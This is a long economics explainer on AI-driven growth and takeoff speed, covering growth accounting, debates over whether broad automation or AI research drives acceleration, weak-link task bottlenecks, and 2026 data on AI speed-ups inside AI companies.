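The simulation follows recent trends in AI progress, which depend on very high rates of investment. For AI computing power to keep growing 3.3-fold a year, the number of chips must grow about 2.4-fold a year, if chips improve by the factor of 1.35 a year that AI 2027 assumed. At that pace, AI spending, now about 1% of world output, would equal today's world output in a little over five years. The six-year singularity therefore requires output to start growing very fast before then, or software improvements to become the main source of AI progress.

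The economic loop can start inside individual companies. Cunningham and colleagues note that Y can stand for one AI company's revenue instead of GDP. That company can buy many more chips as it grows, without waiting for the rest of the economy to grow. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but outside investors still fund most of their spending, so the loop currently depends on what investors expect AI to earn.

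Whether the economy is near the threshold depends on the automation shares. Davidson and colleagues describe these as observable, but good measurements are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. This suggests that f_Y is still small.

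Automation has gone further in software research. Cunningham and colleagues estimated a 9% effect on research productivity, about 60% of the 15% needed for acceleration, so r_S f_S is roughly 0.6. The remaining 0.4 would require AI workers to do about 6% of the tasks in goods production, chip research and general research. Chip research would supply three quarters of that 0.4, so the most useful number to measure next is probably the share of chip research that AI workers already do.

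## Does most growth come from broad automation or from research?

Chip and software research contribute most to meeting the explosion condition, and several heads of AI companies also expect research to be AI's main contribution. Sam Altman of OpenAI has written that AI's effect on scientific progress is likely to "surpass everything else". Erdil and Barnett (2025), in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, argue that this view is very likely wrong. They accept that AI that did only research and development (R&D) would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they expect the same AI to add more by doing ordinary work, before and after it surpasses people at every task.

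### Research in the growth accounts

Their case begins with US labor productivity, or output per hour worked. Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides of the growth-accounting identity gives

g(Y) − g(L) = g(A) + α [g(K) − g(L)]

The last term is capital deepening, the growth that comes from giving each worker more equipment. The official accounts add a small term for changes in workers' age and education. The table compares Erdil and Barnett's figures with newer ones, mostly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

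| Percentage points a year | Erdil and Barnett, 1988–2022 | Newer figures, 1987–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity growth | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Capital deepening | about half of the total | 0.9 |
| Age and education of workers | – | 0.3 |
| TFP growth | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Part of TFP growth due to private research | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Part of TFP growth due to public research | 0.2 | about 0.2 |

Research thus accounts for about 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or 20%. Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the remaining TFP growth to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The United States invests about five times as much in capital as in private research ($5 trillion a year compared with $1 trillion), and capital deepening also contributes about five times as much to productivity growth as private research does.

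The estimate for public research comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), *The Returns to Government R&D*. They examined all major postwar changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies, selected those that were largely unexpected, and tracked productivity for up to 15 years afterwards. The 2023 version attributed about a quarter of postwar business TFP growth to government research, and a December 2025 revision lowers this to about a fifth. The effect on TFP becomes clear only after 8 to 15 years, so research is a slow source of growth unless AI workers can shorten the delay.

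The accounts understate research in two ways. The smaller understatement comes from leaving out what private research earns for the firm that pays for it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D)* explains that the 0.2 points include only spillovers, the benefits to other firms. The paying firm's own returns are counted under capital deepening, where they add about 0.1 points. Including them raises research's share from a fifth to about a quarter.

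The larger problem is that most capital deepening results from better technology. Capital per hour grew by 2.5% a year and output per hour by 2.0%, so four-fifths of the capital deepening only kept capital in proportion to output. Including the capital accumulation that follows from higher TFP raises the contribution of research from roughly 0.5 percentage points a year to about 0.8, or 40% of productivity growth.

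But the 20% and 40% shares are a weak guide to how much either channel will contribute, because they come from an economy in which nobody can buy more workers. Once savings can buy AI workers, growth from capital no longer depends on better technology, and the capital channel could contribute far more than it ever has.

### Equal percentages and equal numbers

Erdil and Barnett also compare elasticities of output, the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%. The elasticity for labor is about 0.6, and they think the elasticity for research is probably a fifth of that, or about 0.12. Even if research caused all TFP growth, an assumption they consider unsupported, the estimates of Bloom and colleagues would imply a research elasticity of only 0.3.

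This comparison favors broad automation because it adds the same percentage to each input. The country spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor, so adding 1% to all labor costs that much more than adding 1% to research labor. Per dollar, additional research labor eventually raises output four times as much as other labor if research labor's elasticity is 0.12, and ten times as much if it is 0.3. Fieldhouse and Mertens likewise find that government research outside defense returns between 140% and 210% a year, and conclude that the government funds far too little of it.

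Diminishing returns should narrow this gap as AI workers multiply. Adding 165 million AI workers to production would double the US labor force and raise output by 52% before any further investment in machines. If they all joined the world's 10 million researchers instead, research input would rise to 17.5 times its current level. Output would eventually rise by 41% if its elasticity with respect to research input is 0.12, which is less than the gain from production, or by about 140% if the elasticity is 0.3. This elasticity therefore determines which use of AI workers raises output more. Estimates from Erdil and Barnett and from Bloom and colleagues differ by more than a factor of two, and nobody has measured the elasticity for so large an increase in researchers.

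Most of the benefit of a discovery goes to people who did not pay for it, so the owner of an AI worker will often earn more by renting it out for ordinary work, even when research would do more for the economy.

### Which jobs AI could take over first

Research might still dominate if AI could automate it long before other work. Erdil and Barnett think the reverse is more likely. They grant that AI is good at abstract reasoning (purely linguistic, logical or mathematical work such as writing reports, coding and proving theorems). But a researcher must also carry out long projects, coordinate with colleagues, operate unfamiliar software and handle equipment. An AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs.

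To support the claim, they guessed which of the 14 tasks listed for medical scientists in O*NET, a US survey of occupations, require only abstract reasoning. The table shows eight of the tasks with the survey's importance scores.

| Task | Importance | Abstract reasoning alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Handling toxic materials safely | 92 | No |
| Evaluating the effects of drugs, pesticides and microorganisms | 91 | No |
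| Planning and directing studies of disease | 87 | No |
| Preparing and analyzing tissue and cell samples | 87 | No |
| Standardizing drug doses and manufacturing procedures | 82 | Yes |
| Writing journal articles | 75 | Yes |
| Writing grant applications | 75 | Yes |
| Using microscopes and other laboratory instruments | 70 | No |

Only six of the 14 tasks, and only one of the five most important, could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Weighted by importance, those six make up 40% of the job. Erdil and Barnett then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and again much of the work required physical presence or complex computer use.

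Some of the labels are debatable. For instance, planning a study may be closer to reasoning than to laboratory work. Medical science is also a poor example for studying takeoff, because the research that most affects the number of AI workers is done largely on computers.

Critics gave further reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so they are among the first people an expensive AI worker could profitably replace. Failed experiments do little harm, so an AI researcher doesn't have to be as reliable as a surgeon. Regulation is light, and AI companies know the work well and have years of their own code to train on. For these reasons, AI research could be automated before most office jobs, even if biology comes later.

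The argument also concerns whole jobs, whereas the growth models depend on the share of tasks that AI workers do. AI can speed up research a good deal without completely replacing any researcher.

### The order of events in 2026

AI has succeeded early in mathematics, as Erdil and Barnett's categories would suggest, since a proof needs no laboratory. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

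AI research is a better test because it involves long projects and decisions about what to try next, and the evidence from it goes against the predicted order. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites METR's three-month investigation inside Anthropic as evidence that AI is already dramatically speeding up AI progress. In *TasteVal*, the best model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts.

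The wider economy has changed much less. Erdil and Barnett expected waves of disruptive automation to transform labor markets before AI caused explosive economic or technological progress. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find small and somewhat mixed effects on the labor market, and most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Fleming (2026) reports in *Q1 2026* that US labor productivity rose by 2.9% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI.

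None of this refutes Erdil and Barnett outright. They were writing about the full automation of research, which has not happened, and large waves of job losses could still come before it does. Slow adoption may also hide what AI can already do in offices. Jason Furman, an economist who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of 35 did (Furman 2026, *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*).

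Slow adoption is probably only part of the explanation. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities that people use on the job. If that is right, AI is advancing faster in AI research than in ordinary office work because the two require different abilities. The order that Erdil and Barnett predicted looks doubtful for AI research but may well hold for laboratory science.

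*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the automation of coding with two methods. One uses how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and the other uses AI companies' revenue. Revenue reflects ordinary work as well as research, so if it kept growing quickly while the speedup leveled off, that would favor Erdil and Barnett.

### Replies and answers

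One objection is that a small contribution from human research is weak evidence about what AI research would contribute. People can keep only a few things in mind at once and think hard for only a few hours a day. They take almost three decades to become scientists, and few have the talent. These limits constrained research however much equipment it had, and AI workers would remove them. Erdil and Barnett answer that software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory machines have already automated large parts of research without an explosion in progress, which suggests that the remaining tasks hold it back. Critics replied in early 2025 that good coding assistants were too new for companies to have reorganized around them. The acceleration at Anthropic since then strengthens that reply.

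Another objection is that GDP is the wrong measure. A cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it would add to output, and AI executives who praise research usually mean benefits like this. Barnett replied that the article does not rank technological progress below other goods. Its claim is that automating R&D alone would raise output much less than automating labor broadly. This clarifies the claim but does not rebut the executives' point. A similar objection is that a country that automated only chip design, cyber operations and weapons research could gain a large strategic advantage with little effect on its GDP.

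The two sides also mean different things by research. Long-run growth depends on new ideas. Benjamin Jones (2026), not the Charles Jones whose growth models appear above, notes in *AI in Research & Development* that US income per person has risen roughly twentyfold since 1870 because people found better ways of doing things. A trip from Illinois to California took five or six months by covered wagon, and more wagons would not have shortened it to five hours. Erdil and Barnett agree that new technology is essential, but they credit much of it to activities outside formal R&D. Barnett adds that inventions depend on infrastructure, tools and other labor to run the experiments and use the results.

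If firms learn by producing, broad automation could cause acceleration without any AI researchers. We can represent this by replacing research input with output in the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ Y^λ A^(1−β)

More AI workers then raise output, output raises A, and a higher A allows the economy to build more AI workers. The explosion condition of Aghion and colleagues becomes r > 1−α, where r now measures the returns to learning from production. If learning were weak, with r at 0.1, AI workers and other capital would have to do more than 90% of goods production before growth became hyperbolic. The condition gives a formal basis to Erdil and Barnett's expectation that broad automation would eventually make growth at least ten times as fast as today.

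Critics also noticed that Erdil and Barnett discuss the feedback from AI software but not from chip technology. Erdil and Barnett do argue that AI could speed up chip supply only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably well beyond it. If so, chip research would progress alongside broad automation rather than ahead of it.

### Output, revenue and acceleration

The dispute is hard to settle because it combines three questions: which channel adds more output now, which earns more revenue, and which determines whether growth accelerates. The answers can differ, as an example shows. Suppose 9 million AI workers make goods and services in the United States, 1 million do general research, and 100,000 do research on AI software, where they perform 80% of the tasks. Each AI worker earns its owner the same amount, and the returns to research are those that Davidson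 and colleagues use.

| | Goods and services | General research | AI software research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Rise in US output within a year | 3.2% | 0.15% | indirect |
| Eventual rise in US output | 5.5% | 5.2% | depends on feedback |
| Contribution to the explosion condition | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Ordinary work earns nearly all the revenue and supplies nearly all the extra output in the first year. General research eventually adds almost as much output with a ninth as many workers. But whether growth accelerates depends mainly on the 1% of AI workers who improve AI software. The contributions add up to 0.90, just below the threshold of 1 for accelerating growth. Growth would accelerate if AI workers also did a little more than 2% of chip research.

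Erdil and Barnett could therefore be right about revenue and near-term output even if research determines takeoff speed. They would also be right about takeoff if a shortage of experiment compute kept additional AI researchers from speeding up software progress. The 0.80 figure would then be smaller, and acceleration would not come until AI workers had taken over much more of the economy.

Revenue is a particularly poor guide to acceleration, because an AI company can use its own models for research without selling anything. It can also keep the resulting software secret, so the usual argument that firms underinvest in research because others get the benefit is weaker for AI companies than for most.

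At present, AI's clearest effect on output comes from building data centers, rather than from the goods or ideas that AI workers produce. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that this construction has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the stock market boom that accompanied it. These figures come from a simulation with the Federal Reserve's economic model and measure extra demand, excluding any productivity gains, which Furman calls "debatable and not large" so far.

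### Positions in late 2026

Erdil later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aimed to automate all work, and now does research at Google DeepMind. In November 2026 he discussed takeoff with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on Patel's podcast, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil said they disagreed mainly about how likely it is that there will be a software intelligence explosion that continues for many factors of ten. He put the chance of this in the next three years at 10% to 20%, because he thought the evidence was too weak to support a higher estimate. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027.

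Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040. In an interview with Patel the year before, he expected it in 2045 or later and did not think an intelligence explosion was plausible, so he has moved somewhat toward the other side. Patel has moved further, and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. This is close to the sequence that Erdil and Barnett rejected, in which AI research is automated first and most other work later.

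Benjamin Jones takes a middle position. He told the San Francisco Federal Reserve in April that faster research could arguably become AI's most important economic effect, but that an idea is often only the beginning of a research project. For instance, predicting a protein's shape does not by itself produce a cancer treatment.

Erdil's forecasts for 2027 are an early test of broad automation. He expects AI systems that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in the same year.

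## Jones and Tonetti: tasks that stay human slow both channels

Adding more AI workers will have a limited effect if people still do some of the essential tasks, whether the AI workers produce goods or do research. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks weak links. They estimate how much weak links held back past growth, then use the results to forecast the effects of AI.

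### An example with two tasks

Suppose that output requires two tasks, in quantities X₁ and X₂, and that the elasticity of substitution between them, e, is 0.5. With equal weights, the CES function becomes

Y = 1 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

One unit of each task gives an output of 0.5. If machines then raise X₁ a thousandfold while X₂ stays at 1, output only nearly doubles, to 0.999. The first tenfold increase in X₁ raises output by 82%, and the remaining hundredfold increase adds only another 10%. The automated task's share of income falls from 50% to 0.1% because its work has become cheap. If the elasticity were 1, output would rise 32-fold.

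The gain is even smaller with a lower elasticity. Unlimited X₁ raises output by only 35% if e is 0.3 and by 19% if e is 0.2.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor mostly run from 0.3 to 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks. Capital and labor replace each other more easily than tasks do, because firms can respond to cheap machines by giving them more tasks. They also note that the share of US business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously. This is what the two-task example would predict, although the data predate most of the boom in AI data centers.

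### How much of past growth came from automation

In the historical accounts, either a person or a machine does each task. TFP growth then has three sources:

g(A) = s k + (1−s) ℓ + z

Here s is capital's share of income, k is the rate at which machines get better at the tasks they do, ℓ is the same rate for people, and z covers everything else, such as higher quality. Newly automated tasks have no term of their own. A firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving. Rearranging the equation makes this gain visible:

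g(A) = (ℓ + z) + s (k − ℓ)

Nobody observes k and ℓ directly, so Jones and Tonetti infer them from the automation rate, x, which is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. As in Aghion and colleagues' model, concentrating people on fewer tasks raises labor productivity by x/(1−e) a year. Subtracting this from the growth of labor productivity (adjusted for changes in labor's share of income) leaves ℓ + z. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, in percentage points a year,

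ℓ + z = 2.3 − 1.7/0.7 ≈ −0.1

k − ℓ = (1.2 + 0.1)/0.35 ≈ 3.6 (with unrounded inputs)

People therefore hardly got better at any given task, while machines improved quickly. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible. They doubt that a college graduate without a computer is much better at writing essays or inverting matrices today than one was in 1950.

The 3.6 points are a minimum if machines tend to take over tasks that use a lot of labor. To support this assumption, Jones and Tonetti cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as complex calculation, are often easy for machines.

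| Sector | Years | TFP growth | Automation rate, x | Machines' lead over people, k − ℓ | Lead if x is half as high | TFP growth lost without new automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 0.1 points | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 0.7 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 2.0 | 20% |
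| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 1.4 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 2.2 | 50% |
| Software and publishing | 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | −1.0 | 50% |

In every sector, machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. The last column shows a thought experiment in which machines keep improving but take over no new tasks after the first year. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth, because the tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that improving them further would hardly have mattered. Growth therefore depended on both new ideas for better machines and giving those machines more of the work.

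The automation rates are the least certain part of the accounts. Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research tool list about 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this method the key "weak link" in their results. If the true rates were half as high, machines' lead in private business would shrink from 3.6 points to almost nothing, and the finding that the lead is at least 3 points would fail in every sector. The January draft put the lead at 5 points or more.

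### Forecasts at two speeds of automation

In Jones and Tonetti's projections, new ideas determine the pace of automation. Ideas follow the usual production function, with λ = 1 and β = 3, so r is one third. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, and as machines improve, firms use them for more tasks. In the slower scenario, automation continues as it has in private business, starting at 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year. In the faster one, machines everywhere improve as quickly as in the computer industry, and automation starts at 4%.

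The January draft had only one scenario, based on past patterns of automation. The newer figures come from the March version and from slides that Jones presented in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

| Version | Slower scenario: income above trend in 2040 | Slower scenario: income above trend in 2060 | Faster scenario: growth in 2040 | Faster scenario: income in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
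| January 2026 | 4% | 19% | – | – |
| March 2026 | 3% | 13% | about 10% | 2.4 times trend |
| May 2026 | 4% | 15% | 13% | 3.2 times trend |

The slower scenario has changed little between versions. In the March version, its growth rate reached only 2.5% by 2075. In the faster scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. Jones and Tonetti still call this explosion slow, because it takes about 40 years. But the simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual trend. Its dates therefore describe an economy that had already changed by 2020, and they would be later for an economy that changed later.

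In the slower scenario, whether machines can ever do the last few tasks makes no visible difference for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do every task, but if 3% of tasks stay human forever, it eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Even machines that were infinitely productive in 95% of tasks would raise output only 3.6-fold.

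### Automating goods tasks and automating research

Automating a fixed set of goods tasks gives a one-time gain. If those tasks receive a share s of income and machines become infinitely good at them, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(e/(1−e))

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so at e = 0.3 unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. People's cognitive work earns about a third of income, and automating all of it would raise output by about 19%. A later article by Jones, which Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes, also arrives at 19% but counts cognitive labor as half of all inputs. A 19% gain from half of all inputs matches an elasticity of 0.2, as in the two-task example.

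The formula understates the gains because it leaves the displaced workers idle. Suppose people who do cognitive work earn half of all wages, and all of them move to the remaining human tasks and do those equally well. The gain at e = 0.3 is then 48% instead of 19%.

Research has a lasting effect on growth. In the March version of the slower scenario, 1% more ideas eventually raise output per person by about 2.9%, including the effect of more capital. Since r is one third, 1% more research eventually raises output per person by 0.95%. If only people did research, and their number grew with the population at 1% a year, income per person would grow by 0.95% a year in the long run.

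But in Jones and Tonetti's model, research uses a constant share of output, so the machines that make goods also do research. Each 1% rise in output therefore leads to a further rise of 0.95%, and long-run growth in income per person becomes

0.95 × 1% / (1 − 0.95) = 19% a year

The economy approaches this rate very slowly because each round of feedback is a little smaller than the last. In the faster scenario, 1% more research raises output by 2.06%. Growth would settle at about 2.1% a year with only human researchers, but growth explodes when research is funded from output.

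Most of the long-run acceleration therefore comes from automating research, but it also requires automation in goods production. If machines stopped taking over new tasks, their share of income would fall toward zero. Ideas would then raise output only by making people better at their work, and 1% more research would add less than 0.2% to output.

The slower scenario is extremely close to the threshold for an explosion. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for the effect of 1% more research:

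(ℓ + x/(1−e)) / g(Y) ≈ (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3

It reaches 1 when the automation rate, x, is 1.75%, and their estimate of x is 1.7%. The January draft was above the threshold, and the March version is below it. We can therefore put more trust in the small gains by 2060 than in any claim about whether growth eventually explodes.

The model uses a single automation process for both goods and research. If AI takes over research sooner than other work, growth could accelerate earlier than in either scenario. The model also has only one kind of idea, with returns of one third, so it leaves out the much higher returns to research on chips and AI software.

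### How fast the human tasks must shrink

The main reply comes from Davidson and colleagues, who find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. To see how fast that is, let N AI workers do a share f of the tasks and let L people do the rest. Their combined labor is

T = [f^(1/e) N^ρ + (1−f)^(1/e) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (e−1)/e

Dividing the AI term by the human term gives their relative importance:

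(f/(1−f))^(1/e) × (N/L)^(−(1−e)/e)

When the elasticity e is below 1, adding AI workers lowers this ratio because their work becomes abundant, while automating more tasks raises it. For AI labor to keep its importance, the ratio of human to automated tasks, (1−f)/f, must fall at least 1−e times as fast as AI labor grows relative to human labor. If e is 0.5 and AI labor doubles every year, (1−f)/f must fall by about 29% a year, since 2^(−0.5) is about 0.71. If e is 0.3, it must fall by about 38% a year.

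The next table uses the same thousandfold increase as the two-task example. AI workers and people start equal in number, each group does half the tasks, and AI labor doubles every year for ten years.

| How fast human tasks shrink | Human share of tasks after ten years | Rise in combined labor |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50% | 2-fold |
| 1.7% a year (private business) | 42% | 2.8-fold |
| 4% a year (faster scenario) | 33% | 4.5-fold |
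| Half the required rate | 15% | 21-fold |
| The required rate | 3% | 272-fold |

The pace of automation matters far more here than the number of AI workers. Jones and Tonetti argue that a thousandfold increase in AI labor achieves little at the historical rates. But automation at even half the required rate gives a 21-fold increase, enough for a rapid takeoff over those ten years, whatever happens later.

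The condition is harder to meet during an explosion because it applies to every doubling of AI labor, however quickly it happens. If AI labor doubled every month, the ratio of human to automated tasks would have to fall by 29% a month. After 20 doublings, only about 0.1% of tasks could still require people. A small group of tasks that machines can never do would eventually stop the explosion. If that group were 3% of tasks, the limit in this example would come after ten doublings. At the recent 3.3-fold annual growth in AI computing capacity, ten doublings take less than six years.

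The falling share of income going to computers counts against the reply, since firms did not find new tasks for computers as fast as computing power grew. AI might differ because the same progress in software can make AI workers both cheaper and able to do more kinds of work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) similarly argues that AI systems crossed an important threshold about a decade ago, when learning one task began to help them with others.

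### The pace of automation in 2026

Nobody has measured the current pace well enough to tell whether the economy meets the condition. Jones and Tonetti's data for private business end in 2023, and most of their industry data end in 2017, so the data reflect almost no effect of recent AI. Their rates are also averages over decades, which could hide a sudden change.

The available employment evidence does not suggest a sudden change. IP Carrier's *Maybe AI is Not Such a Big Job Killer* (2026) quotes the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, who find no sign that machines are replacing workers on a large scale in production or research. They think AI is mostly a tool that makes workers more productive. However, employment figures do not measure the tasks that AI takes over within existing jobs.

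For AI research, we can get a rough figure from Tadepalli's estimates of how much work each doubling of METR's time horizon automates. They imply that the human share of tasks falls by about 92% a year, or by about 65% if the estimate includes shorter tasks.

The required rate is also high because the number of AI workers grows quickly. If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and software efficiency 2.5-fold, the number of AI workers that the world's chips could run grows about eightfold a year. At e = 0.5, the ratio of human to automated tasks would have to fall by 65% a year. The main estimate is well above this rate, and the alternative is right at it. Since METR's tasks are tidier than real research, the rate for AI research could be above or below 65%.

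The rest of the economy depends heavily on robots. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a confused patient with dementia at night. As an example, Jones notes in his slides that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known 2005 robot race. Bayesian Investor instead expects robots to do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030, and the economy to grow at least 30% a year by 2040.

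Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity of substitution stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. This is only partly right, because energy or raw materials could also limit output, and a low elasticity would make that limit just as strict. But an economy can invest in more power stations and mines, while it cannot quickly produce more people. If physical inputs replaced human labor as the weak links, growth would depend on how fast investment could expand them.

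## What AI companies' data showed in 2026

Little of the data behind the growth models is recent enough to show how AI workers affect research. AI companies have newer data and released some of it in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues built their model of AI software research around quantities that these companies could measure. They ask whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stayed the same.

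### Three terms

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their model, research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to research effort. The strength of this loop is the product of three terms:

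loop strength = r × u × v

Here r is the returns to research, λ/β. The proportional rise in research effort when the capability index rises by one point is u. The number of points the index gains when better algorithms raise A by a factor of e (about 2.7) is v.

The condition for acceleration follows from the idea production function. With training compute fixed, the index equals v ln A plus a constant, so research effort is proportional to A^(uv). Substituting this gives

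g(A) = δ R^λ A^(−β) ∝ A^(λuv − β)

Growth therefore accelerates if the loop strength, ruv, is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, staff and experiment compute have each roughly tripled every year. They set v at 6.5, meaning that a tenfold increase in training compute has come with a gain of about 15 points. In using this value, they assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equivalent increase in compute. With r = 1 and v = 6.5, u must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

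Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

### Self-reported speed-ups

Nobody has measured u directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it using Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the baseline. Anthropic released that model in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not established that AI sped up engineers, and one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, so the loop strength is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. For u to reach 15% a point, the same 16 points would have had to make researchers more than nine times as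 productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and argue that even this generous estimate puts the loop below the threshold. There are good reasons to distrust self-reports. In May, METR (2026) noted that participants in its early 2025 study had overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. METR staff gave lower estimates than any other group in METR's own survey of technical workers, possibly because they knew about that result. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk because its sample was small and its answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

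A fourfold gain for staff also raises research effort less than fourfold, since much of research consists of running experiments. An older estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. With that share and an elasticity of substitution of 1 between staff and compute, a fourfold gain for staff multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The table compares this case with several others that apply the speed-up to all research effort.

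| Evidence for the speed-up over 16 points | Rise in research effort | Rise per point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers, low end | 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 |
| Anthropic's survey, with staff a third of research costs | 1.6-fold | 3% | 0.19 |
| METR's survey, high end | 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 |
| Lines of code per Anthropic engineer, up 8-fold | 2.8-fold | 7% | 0.42 |
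| Anthropic's survey, taken at face value | 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 |

The row on lines of code assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time and that the new code is as useful as the old. It does not depend on anyone's impression of their own productivity, but AI systems may well write longer code than people.

The figures in all of these rows may be too low for the most recent models, because they average over 16 points. If all of the fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent rate would be 17% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect u to be increasing, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of its models and its researchers at making decisions about AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time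 in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models of 2025.

The estimate of r is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues take the tripling of algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study, but they also list a study that estimates tenfold progress a year across all of AI development, and another that estimates only 1.5-fold for small training runs. If research inputs still triple each year, r is 2.1 at the higher rate and 0.4 at the lower. With a speed-up of 9% a point, the loop strength is then 1.2 or 0.2. The 0.6 is therefore a rough central value, and the data are consistent with a loop strength already above 1.

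### What companies spend on AI researchers

Company accounts could be more reliable than surveys. A company that wants the most research for its money will spend until the last dollar on each input buys the same amount of research. Suppose it spends a tenth of its research budget on inference for AI workers. Adding 1% more AI workers costs 0.1% of the budget, so it should raise research effort by 0.1%. The share of research spending that goes to inference, p, therefore measures how much copied AI workers contribute to research, at least in the company's own judgment.

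A more capable model makes every copy more useful. Let γ be the proportional increase in the number of AI workers that would be as valuable as one more index point. Then

u = γp

Cunningham and colleagues derive a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3 from older studies of the trade-off between training and inference compute. With that γ, a speed-up of 9% a point would imply that companies spend 30% to 60% of their research budgets on running AI workers. But Cunningham and colleagues think the share is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. If it is 10%, the loop strength is only 0.1 to 0.2. The two methods give considerably different results, which is another reason to suspect that staff overestimate their speed-up.

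The 0.6 also omits replication in the sense of the fixed-chip model. It counts only the gain from making each AI worker more capable, while better software can also make AI workers cheaper to run. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add this second loop. If research on cheaper inference has the same returns as research on training, their condition simplifies to

r p (1 + γv) > 1

The 1 in the brackets represents the additional copies, and γv represents their greater capability. The next table gives the inference share at which progress would sustain its own acceleration, for r = 1 and v = 6.5.

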